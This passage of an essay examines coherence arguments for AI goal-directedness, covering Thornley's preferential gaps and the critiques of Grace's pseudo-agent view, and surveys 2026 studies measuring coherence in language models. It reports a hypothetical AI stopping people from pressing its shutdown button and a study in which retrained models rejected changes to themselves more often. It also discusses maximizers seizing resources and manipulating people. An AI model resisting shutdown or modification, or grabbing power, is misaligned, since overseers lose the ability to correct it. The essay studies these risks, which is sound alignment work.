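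The agent's preferences allow it to pass up A, since it doesn't prefer A to B, and then to take A-minus, since it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. If it does both, it ends up with the egg and a dollar less, even though it knew in advance what the choices would be. But its preferences don't require it to do both. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Under this policy, once it has passed up A, it takes B instead of A-minus. The agent doesn't consider itself worse off for this, because it never preferred A-minus to B.

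Thornley shows that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, assuming that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows in advance what trades it will be offered, and that it can predict its own later choices and take them into account. Suppose the policy rules out B because it is worse than A, leaving only C, which the agent likes even less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent with foresight would have seen that giving up A could lead only to something worse, and would have kept A. If an agent without foresight loses out, Thornley says, its ignorance may be to blame rather than its preferences.

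Yudkowsky was unpersuaded. If an agent had no preference between two goods, he proposed swapping them in whichever direction helped complete a money pump, since the agent would have no reason to object. But Thornley's policy blocks the last swap. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete example of a powerful agent that steers the future without maximizing expected utility and without choosing things that are worse for it. Otherwise, he suggested, Thornley might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences.

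Another critic argued that Thornley had dropped one assumption about preferences only by adding others about foresight and policy, and that an agent with a single gap is barely different from an expected utility maximizer. Thornley agreed with both points but replied that an agent can have any number of gaps, and that one with many might behave quite differently. He also accepted that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, might get something very close to an expected utility maximizer. But he denied that money pumps would probably turn a powerful agent into one if it did not start out that way. The claim he rejected is close to the third step in Grace's restated argument, in which anything that weakly has goals has reason to reform until it strongly has them.

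Following the policy might still fill the gaps over time. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will act from then on as if it preferred the album to the egg minus a dollar, and after enough choices it might behave as if all its preferences were complete. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalizes the policy to address this worry, and proves that an agent following it avoids choosing anything foreseeably worse for it, even under uncertainty. If the agent discovers unexpected choices but no new options, none of its gaps close. If it discovers new options, some gaps may close in practice, but only up to a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, and the agent can compare any two options within a class but none across classes. Then the number of options among which it still picks arbitrarily never falls below the number of classes, however many choices it faces.

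The article compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off toward the hay, its destination is predictable, even though it never preferred hay. A commenter objected that this only moves the problem to when the agent picks a plan, because the agent picks arbitrarily but then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an AI that lets people shut it down. The commenter feared that if such an AI picked a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, it would actively stop people from pressing it.

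The commenter's point matters a lot for goal-directedness, because a mule that sets off arbitrarily and then walks straight to the hay looks about as goal-directed as one that wanted hay all along. So Thornley's argument weakens the claim that reform ends in expected utility maximization more than it weakens the claim that reform makes behavior more goal-directed. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* (2023), suggests that a formal model of how an AI makes decisions is at least sometimes less important than working out what goals, if any, it is likely to develop.

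Thornley's policy seems to fit Grace's agent that will trade anywhere from 10 to 15 blue balls for a red one, though neither of them applies it there. If the range is treated as a preferential gap, the agent has no preference between a red ball and any number of blue balls from 10 to 15, though it always prefers more blue balls to fewer. Suppose it trades 15 blue balls for a red one, and someone then offers 10 blue balls for the red one. The agent refuses because it has already turned down 15 blue balls and considers 10 worse. If it had started by trading a red ball for 10 blue ones, it would give no more than 10 to get a red one back. It avoids the loss without settling on 12 or any other single exchange rate, and what it will accept depends on what it has already given up. Grace's first two hypotheses hold up well here, since the agent looks much like its earlier self and wastes less, but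 it has not become an expected utility maximizer.

The same reading helps with her puzzle about apples and dollars. The agent came to be indifferent between four apples and two because indifference carries over from one comparison to the next, but preferential gaps don't. An agent can have a gap between an apple and $1, and another between an apple and $2, and still prefer $2 to $1 and four apples to two. That last preference gives it its own reason to refuse the trades that would take it from four apples to two, and the policy lets it act on that reason without settling the price of an apple.

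## How much goal-directedness AI will have, and how much is dangerous

Even if incoherent agents do tend to become more coherent, the result may not be dangerous. The case for AI risk that Grace examined in 2022 gives three reasons to expect goal-directed AI: it is economically valuable, training may produce it by accident, and coherence arguments suggest that somewhat goal-directed systems may become more so. Grace objects that these reasons may not all support the same kind of goal-directedness. The argument for disaster requires the kind that makes an agent want control of everything, but markets, training or coherence might favor a milder kind. She still treats coherence as a possible reason to expect goal-directed AI. AI Impacts' *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, a short page that she last edited in September 2024, lists it alongside accidents of training.

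### Pseudo-agents

Utility maximization is the kind of goal-directedness that would make most goals dangerous. A maximizer has reason to control anything that affects what it values, which for many utility functions could include all the resources in the universe. Goals that look compatible can then conflict. Someone who wants everything to be red and someone who wants everything to be a cube could both be happy with red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they will compete for it.

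Katja Grace argues that a system can tend to produce an outcome in many circumstances without taking every good opportunity to produce it. Such a system need not seek everything that would help bring the outcome about. She calls a system a pseudo-agent if it pushes toward particular goals without being a utility maximizer. Exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system can do, so every real agent is at best a pseudo-agent, and what matters is how close it comes to maximizing utility.

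Grace imagines a spectrum of thermostats. An ordinary thermostat is at one end, followed by one with a better algorithm and one that intelligently controls the windows. A system much further along keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the owner's culture and building a vast mining empire. Humans may not be very far along this spectrum, but they already seem to her enough like maximizers to be alarming. She adds that a single spectrum may be too simple, because a tendency to make oneself more coherent may be quite different from evaluating options consistently.

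Grace thinks that many useful systems could be less goal-directed than humans and closer to a thermostat. A weak pseudo-agent makes an outcome much more likely without seeking new ways to achieve it or making itself more consistent. Her example is a house-tidying system made of a huge number of if-then reflexes, such as moving north if its body is in the hallway. With enough well-chosen reflexes, it could tidy the house reliably. It would not search for ways to tidy, so one shouldn't expect it to cope with unfamiliar situations. Grace sees no pressure on it to become more coherent, unless some of its reflexes happen to make it modify itself.

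The tidier is a problem for the argument Grace had restated for Shah, that anything that weakly has goals has reason to reform. Either the tidier doesn't even weakly have goals, although it reliably produces a tidy house, or some things that weakly have goals have no reason to reform. The tidier has no internal pressure to become more goal-directed, but systems like it could still face pressure from outside. One commenter answered that if such systems vary, selection will favor the more strongly goal-directed variants. Grace had raised the possibility of pressure from makers and selection in 2021 but hadn't developed it.

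### What buyers would pay for

Whether selection pushes AI toward goal-directedness depends partly on what people want to buy. Goal-directedness is valuable because a person can give the system an objective and let it work out how to reach it, whereas a non-agentic tool needs somebody to decide what to do and request each piece of work. Weak pseudo-agents do some of this planning, and utility maximizers would do more.

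However, the argument for AI risk also includes the claim that a maximizer with slightly wrong goals tends to bring about very bad outcomes. Grace points out that such a system would be a poor product even if it never threatened the world, because users who can't specify exactly what they want would keep getting unwelcome surprises. Buyers would do better to stop at a level of pseudo-agency that achieves much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefit. She expects this level to be higher than is best for society, since some of the harm falls on other people, but sees no reason to think it is very high. As minor evidence, she notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways.

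This works only if the harm shows up in time for buyers to react. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that people probably won't build systems they know will turn out badly. They worry that people might not notice a slow deterioration, or that methods for controlling AI might work well up to some level of capability and then suddenly fail. Competition can also make a safe product inadequate. An AI system that places political ads might be good enough to win an election and still be harmless, but winning gets harder once the other party has one too.

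Jenner and Treutlein also reject the idea that danger depends on utility maximization. They call a system goal-directed if it fairly reliably ensures that some objective comes about, and they think the danger comes from how hard the objective is. On this view, the house tidier is safe because tidying a house is easy, and a system can likewise drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But if the objective is something that all of humanity can't currently achieve, a system that reliably achieves it must use new and strange methods almost by definition, and most such methods involve steps like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

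If Jenner and Treutlein are right, it is not very reassuring that coherence pushes AI only weakly toward goal-directedness, because demand for difficult work could produce dangerous systems even without that push. But a system could search for new ways to reach an objective while staying within limits on what it may do. They accept that this should be possible, but argue that nobody yet knows how to build such a system for sufficiently difficult objectives. Their reply therefore relies on the difficulty of making AI safe, whereas Grace was questioning whether coherence would make it dangerous.

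Another critic accepted that pseudo-agents are possible but expected them to be only a first generation. This critic thought the AI systems worth worrying about will have become superintelligent by modifying themselves. Such a system could make many changes to itself very quickly, so the critic argued that only its final state matters, not whether each change brings it closer to utility maximization. It will stop when it sees nothing in itself worth fixing.

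This is a good answer to Grace's example of the failed fruit repair, but it does not show that the stopping point must be utility maximization. An agent with preferential gaps that follows Thornley's policy may also see nothing worth fixing. The reply also assumes that the first generation will start modifying itself, but the tidier would not. The critic conceded that if pseudo-agents build later pseudo-agents in a large economy, trust and reliability may influence the results more than coherence does.

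### A finite force and an unknown threshold

Grace's other objection applies even if every force points toward the dangerous kind of goal-directedness. Any such force has finite strength, so it would change a given system at some particular speed. Supposing that a utility maximizer would cause a disaster and a rock would not, causing one takes some amount of goal-directedness. Without investigating both that speed and that amount, nobody can say whether the force will cause a disaster within a particular time.

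Suppose goal-directedness had a scale, and a system started at 2 and gained one point a year. If disaster required a level of 5, the system would reach it in three years. If disaster required 50, the system would take 48 years, and people might have changed or replaced it long before then. No such scale exists, and a coherence argument doesn't establish the starting level, the rate of increase, or the level required for disaster.

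Jenner and Treutlein were less interested in the timing than in whether humanity ever reaches lasting safety. They suspected that this would require AI to do something very difficult, such as preventing anyone else from building AI that destroys the world, and that a system able to do this would be past the threshold by default. They said this view came from fuzzy intuitions, not crisp quantitative arguments. It gives a reason to expect that people will eventually want systems above the threshold, but does not establish where the threshold is or how far coherence would move a system toward it.

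### Grace's two pictures and AI in late 2026

Grace described what the world might look like if each of these objections were correct. In the first world, AI systems trade stocks, direct traffic, try to win elections and try to make Walmart as profitable as possible. They plan strategically, but the Walmart system pursues profit as a person would and doesn't build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains. In the second, demand is mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, OpenAI's text and image generators, which turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about. Companies have no trouble building non-agentic systems, training has never unexpectedly produced an agent, and nobody has observed an incoherent AI making itself more coherent.

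The second picture was wrong about demand. Companies now widely deploy language models as agents that carry out tasks over many steps, and *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) gives this growing use as a reason to ask whether the models are coherent. The first picture, with its many agents pursuing assigned tasks, is closer to the present. But a commercial agent can fall almost anywhere on Grace's spectrum. Developers built these agents deliberately because they are useful, so their spread is evidence about economic incentives but provides little evidence about whether coherence forces are at work.

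Grace's prediction about self-reform seems to have held so far. There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI system noticing a conflict among its own preferences and removing it on its own initiative. But developers do work on consistency. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes training models to track their own reliability and to behave the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. It also expects more pressure toward consistency when several AI agents work together, because each must be predictable enough for the others to plan around it.

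The lack of cases is only weak evidence against Grace's force, because today's models usually have no way to edit themselves. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trained models on new descriptions of themselves, then asked them about modification, replacement and replication. Some of the retrained models rejected changes to themselves more often, sometimes even when the new description contained no goals. But every choice was hypothetical, and no model had access to its own weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. These models therefore don't meet Grace's condition that an agent be able to change its own preferences, however much they might gain by doing so.

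### Coherence in language models

Researchers have measured several things under the name of coherence. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, come closest to the decision-theoretic sense. They gave 23 language models forced choices among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then fitted each model's answers with a utility for every outcome that varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ²:

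P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has a mean one point higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84 percent of the time. The better the formula predicts choices that the researchers held back, the more coherent the model counts as being.

The fit improved steadily as models got larger. The rate of circular preferences among three outcomes fell below 1 percent in the largest models, compared with 25 percent for a model choosing by coin flip. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of their outcomes, as expected utility theory requires.

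The prompts told models to answer only "A" or "B", which left no way to express indifference or a preferential gap. Graham and colleagues point to an experiment by other researchers that added a neutral option to choices between the lives of people from different countries. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, chose the neutral option every time. Some apparent preferences may therefore come from the format of the question.

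Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the preferences extend to new cases in *Incoherent Values?*. They wrote three worse and three better versions of 100 of the earlier outcomes, then had models choose between each of the seven versions and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair. A model counts as coherent on a comparison if improving the outcome never makes the model choose it less often. Across 16 model configurations, this held for 59.5 percent of comparisons on average, ranging from 10.1 to 80.1 percent. When the same models chose directly between two versions of one outcome, they picked the better one about 97 percent of the time. So a model might prefer A to B and an improved A to A, but still prefer B to the improved A, which is a circle like the fruit trader's.

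Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized model did best, and letting a model reason before answering helped at every size:

| GPT-5.4 version | Coherent comparisons, reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because one changed answer in 20 can fail a comparison, and Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighboring versions may be too similar for a model to tell apart. Preferential gaps could also explain some of the failures. A model with a gap between A and B may still have that gap after A is slightly improved, so a forced choice could go either way without contradicting any of the model's preferences. The benefit of reasoning looks a little like Grace's self-reform, but a model that reasons its way to a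 more consistent answer has not changed its underlying preferences.

A model can also rank outcomes consistently without acting on that ranking. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 percent of the time. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, instead tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They first fitted utilities for seven models and measured coherence by how accurately these predicted held-out choices, which was 94.4 percent on average. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won.

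Blind judges, themselves language models, preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The judges could detect effort, because telling the models how important it was to do well improved the writing in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. The models also responded to what the sponsor would fund, since their work was worse when the cause was harmful. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the newest frontier models, and a preference might affect which task a model takes on without affecting how well it writes. Still, their result matters for Grace's argument, which is about conflicts between things an agent wants. If a fitted utility does not motivate a model, a conflict between two such utilities may give the model no reason to resolve it.

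Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured mistakes instead of preferences. They sampled each model's answers repeatedly and divided its error into bias, the part that is the same every time, and variance, the part that changes from one attempt to the next:

error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the share of error due to inconsistency fell as models got larger on easy general-knowledge questions. On the hardest questions it stayed constant or rose, though the trend was noisy. Errors became more inconsistent in all the frontier models tested as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Hägele and colleagues argue that it takes considerable effort to make language models into optimizers. This fits Grace's guess in 2022 that training at the time produced something more like her example of a system that tidies by reflex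 than a maximizer.

A model's error-incoherence, the share of its error that comes from variance, can rise even as its answers vary less. If a small model has an error of 10, of which 4 is variance, its error-incoherence is 40 percent. A larger model with an error of 4, of which 3 is variance, scores 75 percent. Graham and colleagues dispute the measure and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. They asked 16 frontier models 175 questions, 20 times each, and counted answers as incompatible only if no single agent could sincerely hold them together. The models took an average of about 1.06 incompatible positions per question. The questions were clear and mostly had obvious good answers, so the models could be much less consistent on hard problems.

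### Why the trends do not measure the force

The comparisons by scale are between different models and do not follow one agent as it changes. A larger model differs from a smaller one in what it knows and often in how its developers trained it, so its greater coherence does not show that incoherence pushes an agent to become more coherent.

Work on probabilities suggests one way that coherence could improve without any such cause. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models how likely stock returns were to fall in various ranges. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever offers the odds. One model gave two neighboring ranges probabilities of 40 and 38.33 percent, which add up to 78.33 percent, but gave the combined range 81.67 percent. If each winning bet paid a third of a dollar, someone who bought a bet on each narrow range and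 sold one on the combined range at those odds would gain 1.1 cents whatever happened.

The average guaranteed profit from betting against a model ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar staked for the most coherent model to 20 cents for the least coherent. These profits were hypothetical, so the models lost nothing. Models with more coherent forecasts were also generally more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Training for accuracy might therefore make a model's beliefs more coherent even if nobody ever bets against it.

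To measure the force Grace describes, researchers would need an experiment that changes how much incoherence harms an agent and as little else as possible. They could give copies of one agent the same conflicting preferences, place some where the conflict causes losses and others where it is harmless, and let all of them change. If only the first group became more consistent, the losses would be the likely cause. The researchers could then check whether those agents still wanted roughly the same things and had become better at getting them, as Grace's hypotheses about reform predict. They would first have to solve a problem Ngo raised, which is how to identify an agent's preferences independently of the behavior those preferences are supposed to explain.
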